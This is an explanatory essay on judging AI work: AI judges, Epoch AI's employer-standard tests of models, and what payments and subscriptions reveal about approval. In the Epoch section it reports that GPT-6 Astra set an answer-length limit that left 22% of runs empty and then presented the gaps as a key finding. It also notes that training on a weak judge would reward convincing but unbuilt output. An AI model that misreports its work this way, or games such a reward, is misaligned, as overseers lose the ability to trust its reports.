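The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company decide which of two versions was better. Using it as a training reward would be riskier. The judge's makers think it failed because it couldn't operate the design software well enough to inspect the work, and training a model on its scores would reward convincing pictures of things the model hadn't built.

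The human evaluators have less at stake than a real client, who might have to build from the floor plan. They also apply a different standard from clients, who could reasonably accept work somewhat worse than a professional's if it were much cheaper. Most of the models had a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5). The automation rate therefore doesn't predict how much AI work people would buy. It could be too low for clients who mainly want to save money, and too high for clients who would discover faults only after using the work.

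### Meeting an employer's standard

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

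A score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily have approved of it.

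Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

A model that meets most of an employer's requirements can still fail almost every time. Suppose a task has ten essential requirements, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. Even at 90%, it does so about 35% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures are only an illustration.

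Epoch's standard is specific to one employer, and 11 tasks are too few to rank models precisely. But Epoch has more reason than most evaluators to judge the models accurately, since it could save staff time by handing a task over and would have to deal with the mistakes if it did so too early. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Its decision to automate is better evidence of approval than any score on the list, because Epoch has to use the charts. Dropping the task also lowers the average score, since the models can do it.

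### What a payment shows

Payment can separate people who expect to benefit from people who don't, but it shows only what a buyer expected when she paid. A subscriber usually pays before she knows what she will get. A client who pays a freelancer after inspecting the work knows more about what she is buying, though she may still miss a fault that appears months later.

Even when buyers know what they are getting, what they pay depends on how much money they have. A consultant might pay $200 a month for a plan that saves her two hours, while a student who would save ten hours can't afford it. A company that measures value by revenue will count only the consultant. If it trains its models to suit whoever pays most, it will improve them for the consultant's work even where the student would have gained more.

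The person who pays for a product is also often not the person who uses it. When an employer buys a chatbot for its staff, the payment shows that a manager expected it to be worthwhile. Some employees may never open it, and others may use it heavily because it costs them nothing, so neither the bill nor the amount of use shows what employees would have bought with their own money.

Subscriptions add a further problem, because they continue until someone cancels. Suppose 30 of 100 subscribers no longer want a chatbot, and a tenth of those 30 remember to cancel each month. After a month, 97% of the subscribers are still paying, although only 70% want the product. After six months, about 16 of the 30 are still paying. A company could learn more from what happens when a subscriber's bank card expires, since she then has to enter a new number to stay. If many more people leave at that point than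 in an ordinary month, the earlier renewals probably reflected inertia. (Some who leave may have wanted to stay and not got round to it.)

A subscription is also little evidence of the value of any particular answer. Someone who pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages is paying about three cents for each reply, and her renewal doesn't show which replies were worth it. This makes subscriptions more useful for comparing whole products than for training a model, which requires evidence about which answers to repeat. Leaderboard votes do apply to particular answers, but their weakness is that voting is usually free.

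Compulsive spending is the hardest case for the view that payment shows approval. Imagine a companion app that sells extra messages late at night. A lonely user buys them several times a week, regrets it each morning and eventually asks her bank to block the payments. She spent real money and nobody paid her to pretend, yet she didn't endorse the purchases. A higher price might only have made the harm worse, because she wasn't stopping to weigh the cost before she bought.

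The company could check for this by asking users to set a monthly spending limit when they aren't in the middle of a conversation. If people often reached the limit, raised it that night and lowered it the next day, the company would have good reason not to count the extra sales as approval.
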